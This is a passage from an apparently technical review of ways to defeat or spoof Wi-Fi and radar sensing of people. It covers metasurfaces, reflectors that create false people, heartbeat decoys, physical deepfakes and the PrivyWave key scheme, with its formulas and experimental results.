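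Placement partly makes up for this. The power reaching the eavesdropper via the panel falls with the square of the distance from router to panel and the square of the distance from panel to eavesdropper, so the panel works best close to the router. It also works best facing the eavesdropper, but still had some effect facing the opposite way. Even 64 active elements raised the eavesdropper's threshold substantially. In tests with 200,000 packets at each of several data rates, the panel barely changed the share of Wi-Fi packets lost, presumably because random settings improve the channel about as often as they degrade it. The same randomness would disturb motion sensors that the household wants to keep.

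An eavesdropper can remove the panel's effect by averaging the channel just before and just after an inversion: (H + H_meta)/2 + (H − H_meta)/2 = H, where H is the channel without the panel and H_meta is the panel's contribution. This requires phase measurements that stay consistent from packet to packet, which ordinary Wi-Fi hardware does not provide. To counter the attack, Staat, Mulzer and colleagues suggest that the panel could flip a random fraction of its elements instead of inverting them all.

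### When the eavesdropper also has a surface

Staat, Paar and Kumar took a different approach and gave the eavesdropper a metasurface too. They ran the IRShield algorithm on a 256-element panel beside a transmitter in a closed room, where a person walked in circles for about two minutes. Outside, the eavesdropper's receiver was a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with an identical panel next to it. A search algorithm looked for one fixed setting of the second panel that made the received channel as steady as possible.

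A second panel with a fixed setting can counter random changes made by the first, because it reflects a copy of whatever reaches it, including the first panel's disturbance. If the disturbance reaches the receiver directly as m(t) and the second panel adds −0.8m(t), only 0.2m(t) remains, however m varies. The copy is never exact, because each new setting of the first panel sends slightly different signals to the receiver and to the second panel.

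In the best case reported, the second panel raised motion detection from 45 to 86 percent. The outcome depended on which way the defender's panel faced. When it faced the eavesdropper, the readings with and without motion still overlapped considerably after the search. When it faced away, the disturbance was weaker from the start, and the second panel restored almost perfect separation. The search used a different random sequence from the test, so the setting was not merely fitted to one recording.

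Protego, which has only four prepared settings, did much worse. It protects wireless messages instead of hiding movement, and switches between the settings to scramble the signal in every direction except the intended receiver's. An eavesdropper at first misread 76.4 percent of symbols, about as many as by guessing, but only 0.1 percent after tuning a second panel. IRShield's unlimited supply of random settings is therefore an advantage, because a fixed setting of the eavesdropper's panel has to work against all of them at once.

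To find out what decides such contests, Staat, Paar and Kumar also studied a simpler one. They placed two antennas about three metres apart and tuned one panel to strengthen the signal between them and the other to weaken it. The result depended on when each panel was tuned. Tuned separately, the weakening panel reduced the signal by about 10 decibels and the strengthening panel raised it by about 6. When these two settings were combined, the signal ended 2 decibels below its starting level. When the strengthening panel was tuned with the weakening panel already set, the signal ended 1.5 decibels below. When both searches ran at once, it ended about 2.5 decibels above. Each search counted every change in the signal as its own panel's effect, and the weakening panel's search wrongly recorded a reduction of 2.5 decibels.

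When both searches ran together at equal speeds, the weakening panel had the advantage in this test, the reverse of the result in the timing experiment. The strengthening panel won reliably as soon as its search ran faster. When the researchers froze some elements on one panel, the panel with more active elements won, and its margin grew with the difference.

When the strengthening and weakening panels had equal hardware, their positions could determine which one dominated. With the weakening panel 30 cm from one antenna, the strengthening panel dominated only if it was within half a metre of the other antenna. In another test, the weakening panel dominated when it was turned no more than about 30 degrees from the direct line, but it lost this advantage at larger angles because less of its area faced the signal. Even with matching positions, the dominant panel changed from one radio frequency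 to the next, because reflections in the room happened to favour one or the other.

The search method also mattered. Flipping one element at a time, as in the three-element example, worked well without an opponent but badly against one, because the other panel's changes masked the effect of each flip. A greedy genetic algorithm, which varies the best settings found so far and keeps the improvements, did better, as did settings computed in advance from a known antenna position.

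Both panels in these signal-strength tests were tuned using accurate measurements of the channel they were changing. An eavesdropper could plausibly get these, because they own the receiver and can put a panel beside it, but a household that doesn't know where the receiver is could not. The household can still place its panel close to the router, face it towards the side the public can approach from, and keep changing its settings. Neither study tested an eavesdropper who keeps retuning in response, and Staat, Paar and Kumar leave the case where both sides keep changing their panels for future work.

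### False movement and false people

A panel can also imitate particular movements. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues built RISiren, a system that makes a Wi-Fi sensor register human activity in an empty space. They presented it as an attack, but a household could use the same method to appear to be at home. Staat, Paar and Kumar rebuilt RISiren. They chose one panel setting that strengthened the channel and another that weakened it, then used a genetic algorithm to find a sequence of switches between the two. The resulting spectrograms, which show how quickly the reflecting paths change in length, closely resembled those of a person walking or standing up.

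A second panel beside the receiver cancelled the false activity. RISiren uses only two settings, so the panel has to remove only the difference between them. RISiren's abrupt jumps are also easier to detect than the smooth changes a body causes.

*RF-Protect* (Shenoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) makes a radar that tracks movement through walls detect people who are not there. The device is a reflector, simpler than a metasurface, with six antennas spaced about 20 cm apart along a wall, an amplifier and electronic switches. It is intended for a wall that the radar senses through, such as one shared with a neighbour.

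A sheet of metal on the wall would not fool the radar, which subtracts successive measurements to remove anything that stands still. RF-Protect makes its reflection appear to move by exploiting how a chirp radar measures distance. While an echo is on its way back, the radar's own frequency keeps climbing, so a later echo shows a larger difference in frequency. Switching the reflector on and off f times a second shifts the echo's frequency by f, and the radar interprets this shift as extra distance:

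extra distance = v · f / (2s)

where v is the speed of light and s is the slope of the chirp, in hertz per second. The radar in the tests swept from 6 to 7 GHz in 500 microseconds, so s is 2 × 10¹² hertz per second. Switching 40,000 times a second then makes the reflection appear 3 metres behind the reflector, and 80,000 times a second makes it appear 6 metres behind. The controller changes the rate gradually to move the false person nearer or farther, and changes antennas to move them sideways. On-off switching also creates fainter copies at multiples of the frequency, but Shenoy and colleagues found that these were usually much weaker than a real person's echo.

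The defender does not need to know where the radar is. A different radar position rotates the false path, and a different chirp slope stretches or shrinks it. If the slope were twice as steep, the 3 metres would become 1.5. Since the device only reflects, its signal disappears when the radar stops transmitting. A transmitter that sends false echoes would take a moment to react, so an operator could expose it by briefly switching the radar off.

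The paths come from a generator network trained to fool a discriminator, as GRAW's policy is, because a false person who walked in circles all day would soon look fake. Shenoy and colleagues trained both networks on 7,000 recordings of people moving freely in an office, each about ten seconds long. They then used the reflector to reproduce 45 generated paths in a home and 45 in an office. Not counting any shift or rotation of the whole path, the median error in the paths the radar measured was 13 cm in the home and 24 cm in the office, where metal cabinets also disturbed the tracking of real people.

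Two tests examined whether the generated paths were realistic. One used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of data are, scaled so that two sets of real paths score 1. Lower is better:

| Type of path | Scaled distance from real paths |
|---|---|
| Generated by the network | 1.229 |
| One real path repeated | 1.867 |
| Straight lines at constant speed | 2.022 |
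| Random motion | 3.440 |

In the other test, 32 people each judged five real and five generated paths. They labelled 93 of the 160 real paths and 89 of the 160 generated ones as real, a difference easily due to chance (p = 0.65). But people looking at drawn paths are a weak substitute for a network trained to spot fakes, and both tests used the generator's output, not what the radar recorded from a reflector with only six directions. A radar operator could also notice that the false people can walk through walls and that their echoes do not vary in strength as a real body's do. Several radars around the building could together expose a single reflector.

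RF-Protect adds false people to what the radar detects but does not hide the real ones. It can keep a burglar from learning that a house is empty, since the radar always shows someone moving, but it hides the number of occupants only if the false people come and go. If four false people are always present, an operator who works this out can subtract four from every count. Shenoy and colleagues calculated how much the observed count reveals about the true one in a home with four occupants, each moving a fifth of the time. It revealed the least when each false person was present about half the time, and even less as the number of possible false people grew.

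A phase shifter in the reflector makes a stationary false person appear to breathe. In the best case for the defender, an operator who sees one real and three false breathing patterns can identify the real one only by chance, a quarter of the time.

### A false heartbeat

*MetaHeart* (Zivanovic, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the pulse, with a programmable panel from Rice University designed to send a malicious radar a false heartbeat in real time. Unlike the motor in *Anti-Sensing*, the panel has no moving parts. The radar detects movement from the phase of the echo, so a stationary panel appears to move when it changes the phase of the wave it reflects.

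*Spoofing Eavesdroppers with Audio Misinformation* (Shaikhanov, Al-Madi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, from largely the same team, that uses such a panel against a radar that reconstructs phone calls from the vibrations of the handset. The panel consisted of tiny metal rings with gaps, laid on a semiconductor in 18 columns. A voltage between −10 and 0 volts changed how well the gaps conducted, which changed the phase of the reflected wave. The team measured which voltage gave which phase, then worked backwards from the vibration they wanted the radar to detect to the voltages needed. In a test with more than a thousand words, the radar recovered none of the real speech, while a speech recogniser transcribed the false speech with an average word error rate of 2.29 percent.

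A panel has to shift the phase more widely for a heartbeat than for speech, because a heartbeat moves the chest much farther than speech moves a handset. But the shift has to happen only once or twice a second, and the panel of Shaikhanov and colleagues had a wider phase range at slow switching speeds than at the speeds needed for speech. MetaHeart's panel may differ in its details.

Zivanovic and colleagues tested MetaHeart with the user absent, when the radar should detect a person who isn't there, and with the user present, when the false heartbeat has to override a real one. Accuracy across both cases was above 98 percent. The second case is harder, but if the two counted equally, its accuracy must have been above 96 percent, even if accuracy in the first was perfect.

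The figure measures how reliably the radar's inference followed the false signal. The real heartbeat may still have been in the recording, where a more careful operator might look for it. Whether it can be distinguished depends partly on where the panel stands, and Zivanovic and colleagues analysed which positions within the monitored area allow effective spoofing. If the panel is on a desk half a metre in front of its user, a radar that can separate objects a few centimetres apart could detect a second heartbeat next to the real one. The two echoes would mix if the panel and the user's chest were at the same distance from the radar.

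## The trade-off between disruption and physiological plausibility

When a motor or a panel adds a false heartbeat, the real one usually stays in the recording. The operator is less likely to look for the real heartbeat if the false one is believable.

### Noise and decoys

Noise is a disturbance that doesn't resemble a body signal, such as white noise from a loudspeaker or IRShield's random reflections. Strong noise can keep the operator from measuring a pulse, but the operator can tell that the data are missing and then move the sensor, wait for the disturbance to stop or find out who is causing it. A decoy is a false signal that resembles a real one. If it works, the operator records a wrong pulse and has no reason to investigate.

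The spread of human heart rates gives a rough idea of how much more error a decoy causes than noise. *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate* (Quer, Gouda and colleagues, 2020) analysed nearly 33 million daily values from 92,457 American adults who wore Fitbit trackers. The average resting rate was 65.5 bpm, with a standard deviation of 7.7 bpm between people. An operator who receives only noise can do little better than guess 65.5 bpm for a stranger. If the rates follow a normal distribution, this guess is wrong by 0.80 × 7.7 = 6.1 bpm on average. It would be less accurate for the seated adults in Google's radar test, probably because momentary pulses vary more than daily resting rates. If the defender's decoy runs at the resting rate of a random person from the same population, and the operator believes it, the average error is 1.13 × 7.7 = 8.7 bpm, which is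 worse than guessing 65.5 bpm without any data.

The gain of 2.6 bpm is modest. More importantly, an operator who believes the decoy doesn't try to recover the true pulse. Against an automatic system that nobody checks, noise may protect a person just as well, and it is easier to produce.

PrivyWave, a device by Gao and colleagues, falls between the two. It plays several false heart rhythms at once, for example at 53, 79 and 101 bpm. Each rate is plausible on its own, but one person could not produce all three alongside a real heartbeat. The operator will know that most of the rhythms are false but still has to work out which one is real.

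### The largest error a detector will let through

The trade-off can be written as an optimisation problem. Let x be a genuine recording, x′ a recording made with the perturbation running, h the true heart rate and f the operator's model. A detector D examines a recording and either flags it as false or accepts it. The defender's problem is to

maximise E|f(x′) − h|

subject to max over D of [ P(D flags x′) − P(D flags x) ] ≤ κ

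The expression in brackets is the share of false recordings that the detector flags, minus the share of genuine ones it flags. If a detector that looks for two strong peaks in the heartbeat band flags 70 percent of false recordings and 10 percent of genuine ones, the difference is 0.6. Setting κ = 1 imposes no limit, so the defender can use noise or a pulse of 220 bpm. With κ = 0, even the best possible detector flags false and genuine recordings equally often. The largest possible error falls as κ falls, but not to zero. A decoy that uses a stranger's heart rate cannot be told from a genuine recording by rate alone, and it still causes an average error of 8.7 bpm.

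How small κ needs to be depends on how the operator works. Suppose one in 1,000 visitors to a shop wears a decoy, and the shop's detector catches every decoy but also flags 1 percent of genuine recordings. It flags about eleven of every 1,000 visitors, ten of whom wear no decoy, so the shop may soon stop following up the alarms. An employer watching one desk all day has an easier task because the evidence accumulates. If the detector flags 5 percent of half-minute windows from a decoy and 1 percent of genuine ones, an eight-hour day yields about 48 flags for someone wearing a decoy and 10 for someone without one. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole period of observation.

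Nobody can try every possible detector, so designers use substitutes. For *RF-Protect*, the substitute was the discriminator network. *Anti-Sensing* simply fixes a permitted range for the motor's rate and another for its amplitude. A permitted range of rates is the crudest kind of detector, and it shows the trade-off plainly. If the operator accepts only rates from a to b, the largest error for a true pulse h is whichever is greater, h − a or b − h:

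| Rates the operator accepts | Largest error for a pulse of 65 bpm | Largest error for a pulse of 80 bpm |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 109 bpm (lowest and highest personal averages in the Fitbit data) | 44 bpm | 40 bpm |
| 50 to 100 bpm (limits in *Anti-Sensing*) | 35 bpm | 30 bpm |
| 50 to 80 bpm (95 percent of men in the Fitbit data) | 15 bpm | 30 bpm |
| Within 6 bpm of the person's own average | 6 bpm | 6 bpm |

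The last row has the greatest effect. Quer and colleagues found that one person's daily resting rate varies with a standard deviation of only about 3 bpm, so a range of 6 bpm either way covers most days. *Testing the Impact of Intensive, Longitudinal Sampling on Assessments of Statistical Power* similarly reports that about 99 percent of individuals varied less than the population as a whole. An operator who knows a person's usual resting rate can therefore reject almost any decoy that would be very misleading. But the operator needs genuine recordings to learn that rate, and if the person wore the decoy from the first day, the recordings show only the decoy's usual rate. The narrow range also applies only at rest, since an awake person's pulse varies far more over a day.

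Decoys that each stay inside a permitted range can still be implausible as a group. If a defender's true pulse is 65 bpm and the range is 50 to 100 bpm, a false rate of 100 bpm produces the largest error. But if every defender chose that rate, the operator would see an improbable number of people with a pulse of exactly 100. The defenders would have to spread out their false rates, and most would have to settle for a smaller error in the operator's reading.

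### What a believable body signal looks like

*An Overview of Algorithms for Contactless Cardiac Feature Extraction from Radar Signals* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives normal resting rates of 6 to 30 breaths and 60 to 96 heartbeats a minute. The lower limit for heart rate is too strict to use as a test of plausibility, because the average and spread in the Fitbit data imply that about a quarter of adults have a daily resting rate below 60. Radar can also recover the intervals between beats and approximate an electrocardiogram, so an operator with good equipment can check much more than the rate.

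*Heart Rate Variability Monitoring Based on Doppler Radar Using Deep Learning* (Yuan, Fan et al., 2024) reports that breathing moves the body surface by 4 to 12 mm and a heartbeat by less than 0.6 mm. The movement also depends on where the radar points. *An FMCW Radar for Localization and Vital Signs Measurement* (Sacco, Piuzzi et al., 2020) cites maximum chest excursions of 4.33 mm at the front, 1.21 mm at the side and 1.71 mm at the back. *Assessment of Human Respiration Patterns via Noncontact Sensing Using Doppler Multi-Radar System* reports that when a person held their breath, the heartbeat signal was 14.4 dB stronger at the chest than at the abdomen, or about five times the amplitude. An operator with a narrow radar beam could therefore check whether a heartbeat signal comes from the right part of the body.

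The intervals between a healthy heart's beats vary, according to *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* (Shaffer and Ginsberg, 2017). The usual measure of this variation is SDNN, the standard deviation of the intervals between normal beats. Over 24 hours, an SDNN of 100 milliseconds or more is normal for a healthy adult and less than 50 is reduced, according to *The association between heart rate variability and early kidney damage*. Those figures include the difference between day and night, so a half-minute recording would normally show less variation.

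Fan and Deng (2024), in *Chest Wall Motion Model of Cardiac Activity for Radar-Based Vital-Sign-Detection System*, studied motion-capture and radar recordings of 17 healthy people holding their breath. They divided each heartbeat into ten phases, during which the chest speeds up, slows down and reverses several times. In their model, the heart's contraction lasts 70 to 90 percent as long as its relaxation, and a beat lasts 0.82 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08 seconds. Breathing is also asymmetric, and Yuan and colleagues model an inward breath as part of a parabola and an outward breath as an exponential decay. *A Chest‐Laminated Ultrathin and Stretchable E‐Tattoo* describes much smaller chest vibrations, of only a few micrometres, with two distinct peaks in each heartbeat.

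A heartbeat, like breathing, produces weaker harmonics at multiples of its rate, such as 140 and 210 bpm for a pulse of 70 bpm. Beltrão and Schroeder (2023), in *Recent Developments in Contactless Monitoring Vital Signs Using Radar Devices*, describe an estimator that calculates the heart rate from several of these harmonics, because breathing interferes less with them, and then selects the most reliable results. A decoy that moves as a pure sine wave has no harmonics, so this estimator might ignore the decoy and report the real pulse, although it was not designed to resist decoys.

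The heart speeds up as a person breathes in and slows down as they breathe out. This coupling is easy to see at rest and during sleep but usually disappears during exercise, according to *Modulations of Heart Rate, ECG, and Cardio-Respiratory Coupling Observed in Polysomnography*. In *Acute cardiovascular responses to slow and deep breathing in normotensive men and women*, a study of eleven people, one measure of this change in heart rate averaged between 3.6 and 11.7 bpm, depending on how they breathed. *Assessing cardiorespiratory interactions via lagged joint symbolic dynamics* describes two other forms of coupling. Heartbeats may fall at the same points in the breathing cycle for short stretches, or the interval between the last heartbeat and the next inward breath may stay steady. Individuals differ widely, so a short recording without visible coupling is only weak evidence that the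 signal is fake.

A decoy that reads exactly 72 bpm at rest for six months would eventually look odd, because real resting heart rates drift slowly. For most people in the Fitbit data, the resting rate typically varied by only 3 bpm within a week, and for about 80 percent it never varied by 10 bpm or more in a week. The average also changed by 2 bpm over the year, peaking in early January and reaching its lowest point in late July.

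A person's pulse rises when they climb stairs and takes time to settle after they sit down. *Multimodal chest surface motion data for respiratory and cardiovascular monitoring applications* (Shafiq and Veluvolu, 2017) presents chest recordings from eleven people, including recordings of recovery after exercise, irregular breathing and held breath. A designer could use such recordings to make a decoy that imitates more than a person sitting still.

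### How the wrist motor compares

The motor in *Anti-Sensing* passes the simplest plausibility test by keeping its rate within the permitted range, because its designers expect a system to treat any rate outside that range as noise. A rate of 98 bpm would be very high as a daily resting average but normal for someone who has just walked to their desk.

The amplitude limit of 25 range bins (22.5 cm) does much less to keep the signal plausible. It is about 375 times the largest displacement caused by a heartbeat. The designers chose it because a human body occupies about 46 cm (roughly 50 bins) in the radar image. The limit keeps the reflector within the body's depth but does not require it to move like a chest. The paper does not report which amplitudes the optimiser chose for the five wearers.

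The operator sees the motor's movement only after it has mixed with the chest's echo. In the earlier example, where the copper reflector supplied a tenth of the echo, a 0.3 mm heartbeat contributed 0.27 mm to the recovered movement. A 6 mm motor movement would contribute only 0.6 mm, the upper limit for a real heartbeat. Its peak in the spectrum would be 2.2 times as high as the heart's, enough to mislead software that picks the highest peak, but the heart's peak would remain visible. A larger motor movement would make the heart's peak harder to notice, but its contribution would exceed the limit for a real heartbeat. A radar that can separate the wrist from the chest would still measure the full 6 mm.

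The motor's motion, which the algorithm models as a pure sine wave, fails most of the other tests. At 98 bpm, every cycle lasts 0.612 seconds, and the rate doesn't change with breathing or exertion. The movement also has none of the ten phases of a heartbeat. A real servo motor moves less smoothly than the model, but its jerks would not produce the harmonics of a heartbeat.

The microcontroller driving the motor could instead play back a recorded series of beats, though this would make the decoy somewhat less disruptive. A 30-second window can separate rates about 2 bpm apart, so if the decoy's rate wanders evenly over 6 bpm, its energy spreads over about three neighbouring rates. Each peak is then about 58 percent as high as the single peak from a steady rate. The real heart's peak spreads in the same way, so the decoy can still produce the larger peak, but it no longer has the advantage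 of being steadier than a heart.

A recorded heartbeat would not match the wearer's own breathing, which the radar also detects, so the decoy needs a breathing sensor and has to speed up with each inward breath. Exertion is a harder problem. A decoy that always ran 12 bpm faster than the wearer's heart would speed up correctly on the stairs, but it would also reveal every moment of stress to the operator. A decoy controlled by a motion sensor could instead speed up after a climb but not during a difficult phone call. *Anti-Sensing* measured only the error in heart rate, so its tests do not show how easily a trained detector would spot even the simple version.

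*A-Live* (2026) proposes a way to check that a live person is using a device, based on the hypothesis that machines have difficulty copying the body's tiny movements. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods for Security in Neurotechnology* (2026) is less optimistic about such checks, noting that a synthetic signal only has to reproduce the features the target system extracts. Both can be right, because a motion that is hard to copy exactly may be easy to copy well enough for a particular sensor.

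### Three levels of success

Kortz and colleagues define three levels of success for a false signal. Let M′ be the measurement the sensor makes during the manipulation, and M the measurement it would make if the imitated event were really happening. Write Φ(M) for the features that the software extracts from M, and g for the inference function. The levels, from weakest to strongest, are

inference: g(Φ(M′)) = g(Φ(M))

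features: Φ(M′) ≈ Φ(M)

measurement: distance(M′, M) ≤ τ

where τ is a tolerance set by the sensor's own noise.

A decoy meant to look like a pulse of 98 bpm can succeed at three levels. It succeeds at the inference level if the software reports 98 bpm, and at the feature level if the spectrum also looks like that of a person with that pulse. The recorded sample in *Anti-Sensing* fails at the feature level because its spectrum has a second peak at the true pulse of 86 bpm. A decoy succeeds at the measurement level if the raw data match a genuine recording to within the noise.

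The level at which a decoy must succeed depends on what the operator examines. Success at the inference level is enough if the operator reads only the final number. An operator who inspects the spectrum can expose a decoy that fails at the feature level. If a decoy succeeds at the measurement level, no software working only with that sensor's data can expose it, although a camera or a person who sees that the chair is empty still could. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) lists the usual checks against false signals, which are comparisons across time, frequency and angle and a search for unusual motion. A signal that is right in only one of these respects is likely to fail.

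### Physical deepfakes

In November 2026, Kortz and colleagues showed that a metasurface can come close to the measurement level for Wi-Fi sensing. Their method makes the radio channel replay a recording of a real event, such as a person walking. Like RISiren, it could make an empty home look occupied.

The method starts with a recording of the channel during the event. The designer then places a panel of 256 two-state elements in the room, tries many random and structured settings, and records the channel each one produces. These measurements train a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts the channel for any setting. One part of the network adds up the individual elements' contributions, and another treats the panel as a 16 by 16 image to account for how neighbouring elements affect each other.

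For each moment of the recording, the designer searches for a panel setting whose predicted channel matches the recorded one. Each element has only two states, so the designer cannot follow a gradient directly. Instead, the designer gives each element an adjustable number, rounds it to one of the two states before every prediction, and updates it as if it had not been rounded. The designer then tries flipping single elements and pairs. Finally, the panel plays the settings at the speed of the original recording.

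Training the surrogate from scratch took about 30,000 measurements. When the receiving antennas were moved slightly, a trained surrogate needed fewer than 1,000 new ones. The search took about 3.5 seconds for each moment on a powerful graphics processor, so the designer has to prepare the sequence in advance.

In the laboratory, the team reproduced walking, clapping and sitting down. They measured the error as the energy of the difference between the false and recorded channels, divided by the energy of the recorded channel. For one pair of antennas at one frequency, the error was between −37.3 and −36.3 dB, or about 0.02 percent. Repeated measurements of an unchanged room differed by −41.1 dB, or 0.008 percent.

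The task is harder when a single setting has to produce the right channel at many antennas and frequencies. Across 16 antenna pairs and a bandwidth of 160 MHz, the error for clapping rose to −26.7 dB, which exceeded the tolerance. Kortz and colleagues had set that tolerance so that 1 percent of repeated genuine measurements would exceed it. When they added noise to imitate a worse sensor, the tolerance widened and the success rate approached 100 percent. *Threat Vectors* similarly argues that brain recordings are harder to forge than a pulse because many channels have to be consistent with one another.

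The criterion is stricter than a real operator could apply, because it compares the false channel with one particular recording. Two genuine recordings of a person clapping differ by far more than the sensor's noise, so a false signal can fall outside the tolerance and still look like ordinary clapping. But a household that played the same recording every evening would reveal that the signal was false, even if each copy were perfect, because no real movement repeats exactly.

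Earlier metasurface methods are easier to detect in the raw data. RISiren produced the intended pattern of Doppler shifts (the frequency changes caused by movement), which would have misled a classifier that uses them. But the raw channel jumped back and forth in rectangular steps, which natural movement does not cause. Kortz and colleagues make the same criticism of IRShield. One of the radar forgeries that Han and colleagues review uses an analogue phase shifter, which can avoid such steps.

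### False breathing and false activities

Kortz and colleagues next tested the method on ordinary Wi-Fi devices, using the unencrypted beamforming feedback that these devices send to a router. They recorded the feedback while a person breathed ten times a minute, replayed the recording with the panel, and applied three published methods for estimating breathing rate:

| Estimator | Rate from the genuine recording | Rate from the deepfake |
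|---|---|---|
| LeakyBeam | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Kanda and colleagues' method | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| BFMSense | 10.2 | 10.2 |

The team had not optimised the false signal for any of the three. The test covers only one breathing rate, but the result is encouraging for defenders, because a household can collect the same feedback as an eavesdropper outside and check how its panel changes that feedback.

When an operator measures the channel with their own receiver, the defender cannot check the result directly. Kortz and colleagues tried two indirect methods. In the first, they placed an antenna at the mirror image of the receiver's position across the line between the transmitter and the panel, and used the symmetry to infer what the receiver would measure. In the second, they rebuilt the setup in a different room, prepared the panel's settings there and then moved the panel. Both methods had an average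 error of about −14.5 dB, or 3.5 percent, far higher than in the laboratory.

The target was a classifier that distinguished clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving. It was right 92.0 percent of the time on genuine recordings, and guessing would give 20 percent. The share of recordings that it assigned to the intended activity was as follows:

| Recordings | Mirrored antenna | Replica room |
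|---|---|---|
| Originals that the panel was meant to reproduce | 90.7% | 46.7% |
| Deepfakes | 58.0% | 34.0% |
| Deepfakes with their moments in random order | 19.3% | 20.7% |

With the mirrored antenna, the deepfakes did nearly three times as well as chance, and the order of their moments clearly mattered. The replica's result is much weaker. It varied by 13.4 percentage points between test rounds, and the panel was copying originals from the other room, most of which the classifier already misread. When the classifier misread a deepfake, it usually labelled it as clapping or walking. Kortz and colleagues attribute this to errors that change from packet to packet and resemble fast movement, which mask slow activities such as sitting down.

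The classifier had to choose one of the five activities and could not reject a recording as false, so the 58 percent measures only success in misleading the classifier. A detector trained to identify packet-to-packet errors might have flagged many of the same recordings.

The panel can also imitate an object without knowledge of the sensor. The team measured the reflections of three metallic targets and found a panel setting that copied each one. Each copy matched its target more closely than any two targets matched each other, and this held as the team moved the panel over about 44 cm. This would let a defender replace an object with a panel, but an object is much simpler than a breathing person.

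### Why hiding a person is harder than inventing one

All of these results assume that nothing else is happening in the room. To invent a person in an empty room, the defender needs

H_meta = H_false

where H_meta is the panel's contribution to the channel and H_false is the recorded effect of the imitated event. The defender knows it in advance and can spend hours preparing the panel. If a real person is present, the panel also has to cancel their effect on the channel:

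H_meta = H_false − H_real

The defender doesn't know H_real in advance, so they have to measure or predict it, work out its effect at the operator's receiver and set the panel before the person has moved on. A search that takes 3.5 seconds per moment is far too slow. The person's body also alters the paths between the panel and the receiver, so the surrogate becomes less accurate as they move. Kortz and colleagues state that the prepared settings become outdated when people move.

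Even a short delay leaves much of the signal in place. If a device cancels a sine wave of frequency f with a copy that arrives t seconds late, the share of the amplitude that remains is

2 sin(πft)

If cancellation lags by 50 milliseconds, 45 percent of the heartbeat movement remains at a pulse of 86 bpm. At 15 breaths a minute, the same delay leaves only 8 percent of the breathing movement, but for a 5 mm movement that is 0.4 mm, about as large as a heartbeat and possibly enough to show that somebody is there. Predicting the next heartbeat avoids the delay, but if a beat comes 0.08 seconds earlier or later than predicted, about 70 percent of it remains.

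*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on a different security problem, likewise notes in passing that faking a person's presence to physical sensors may be easier than hiding a real one perfectly. Hiding someone requires removing their signal from every antenna and frequency at once, whereas a fake signal only has to resemble one of the many things a person might do.

A defender who is present can leave the real signal in the recording and mask it with a stronger false one, as the wrist motor and MetaHeart do. The actuator worn under clothing goes further by adjusting to the wearer's chest movements. Its advantages over a panel across the room are that it can sense the movement it has to correct at the source and that it sits at almost the same distance from the radar as the chest. But its success rate of more than 80 percent is also measured at the inference level, and an operator could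 still search the raw data for traces of the wearer's own heartbeat.

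## Decoys that authorised sensors can remove

The motors and panels described so far mislead every radar in range, including any that the wearer depends on. For example, someone might have a bedside radar that calls an ambulance when it detects no pulse, and wear a motor running at 72 cycles a minute to confuse a neighbour's radar. If the wearer's heart stops, the motor keeps going, and the bedside radar may go on reporting 72 bpm. Turning the motor off whenever the bedside radar takes a reading would also give the neighbour's radar a clean reading.

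The alternative is a decoy that the authorised sensor can remove and other sensors cannot. VitalHide, a proof of concept by Gao and colleagues, first explored this idea, using phone vibrators and actuators in fabric to produce false heartbeats. The vibrations made unauthorised sensors less accurate, but the work included no security analysis or systematic test of the removal step. PrivyWave, the device described in earlier sections that produces several false rhythms, develops the idea more fully.

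### A secret list of heart rates

PrivyWave is modelled on encryption. A program generates a key by drawing p heart rates at random from a plausible range. The wearer's device moves at all p rates at once, and the wearer shares the key with the authorised sensor. Every nearby sensor records the same mixture of p false rhythms and one real one. The authorised sensor applies a band-stop filter at each rate in the key, which removes movement close to that rate, and then runs its usual heart-rate software on the remaining signal. For example, if the pulse is 65 bpm and the key is 53, 79 and 101 bpm, an outsider's sensor records four rhythms, while the authorised sensor can filter out all but the pulse.

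The device is a flat silicone pad for a chest pocket, about 10 mm thick, with a grid of 25 connected air cells. A pump and valve inflate it in short puffs, and aluminium foil on the outside strengthens its radar echo. Because the pad physically moves, it affects sonar as well as radar. It needs an external power supply, so the wearer has to stay in one place.

To play three rates on one pad, the software adds three sine waves and triggers a 25-millisecond puff each time the sum rises through zero. It computes ten seconds of this pattern and plays it three times to fill a 30-second recording. An outsider can therefore remove the decoys by subtracting the recording from a copy of itself shifted by ten seconds, which cancels anything that repeats exactly. By the formula for a late cancelling copy in the previous section, a steady pulse of 65 bpm would keep its full strength, but one of 60 or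 66 bpm would disappear with the decoys. A longer pattern that never repeats would prevent this.

### Why an outsider should have to guess

Gao and colleagues let the outsider know everything about the system except the key. The outsider sees p + 1 rates, s₁ to s_(p+1), and has to pick the real one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that s_j is the real rate is proportional to

f_true(s_j) × ∏ f_decoy(s_i), with the product running over all i other than j

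where f_true(s) is the probability of a real pulse at rate s and f_decoy(s) the probability of a decoy there. If pulse and decoys come from the same distribution f, this is the product of f over all the rates, whichever one the outsider has in mind. All the rates are then equally likely to be real, and the outsider guesses right with probability 1/(p+1). With three decoys that is 25 percent.

The argument needs the rates to be distinct. If two coincide, the outsider may notice that one rhythm looks doubled and learn something from it. There are p(p+1)/2 pairs among p + 1 rates. If each rate is equally likely to take any of N values, a given pair coincides with probability 1/N, so the probability of any coincidence is at most

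p(p+1)/2N

and the outsider's advantage over guessing cannot exceed this.

For three decoys the bound is 6/N. Gao and colleagues set N at 2¹⁶, or 65,536, which makes the bound negligible, and describe this as steps of 0.12 bpm between 45 and 180 bpm. But such steps give only 1,125 values, which raises the bound to 0.5 percent. A 30-second recording has a resolution of 2 bpm, so only about 68 values can be distinguished and the bound rises to 9 percent. The paper also calls equally likely values the worst case, but they are the best case, because any other distribution makes coincidences more common. The decoys would still protect secrecy, since even an advantage of 9 percentage points would leave the outsider wrong about two times in three.

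### What the operator already knows

The assumption that the pulse and decoys come from one distribution matters far more. An operator usually has some idea of what a resting pulse should be, and that knowledge is not built into the key generator. When the distributions differ, the probability that s_j is real is proportional to f_true(s_j)/f_decoy(s_j). If the decoys are drawn uniformly, it is proportional to f_true(s_j) alone.

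Suppose the operator expects a resting rate of 62 ± 5 bpm (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5) and sees 53, 65, 79 and 101. Each rate gets a weight of exp(−z²/2), where z is its distance from 62 in standard deviations:

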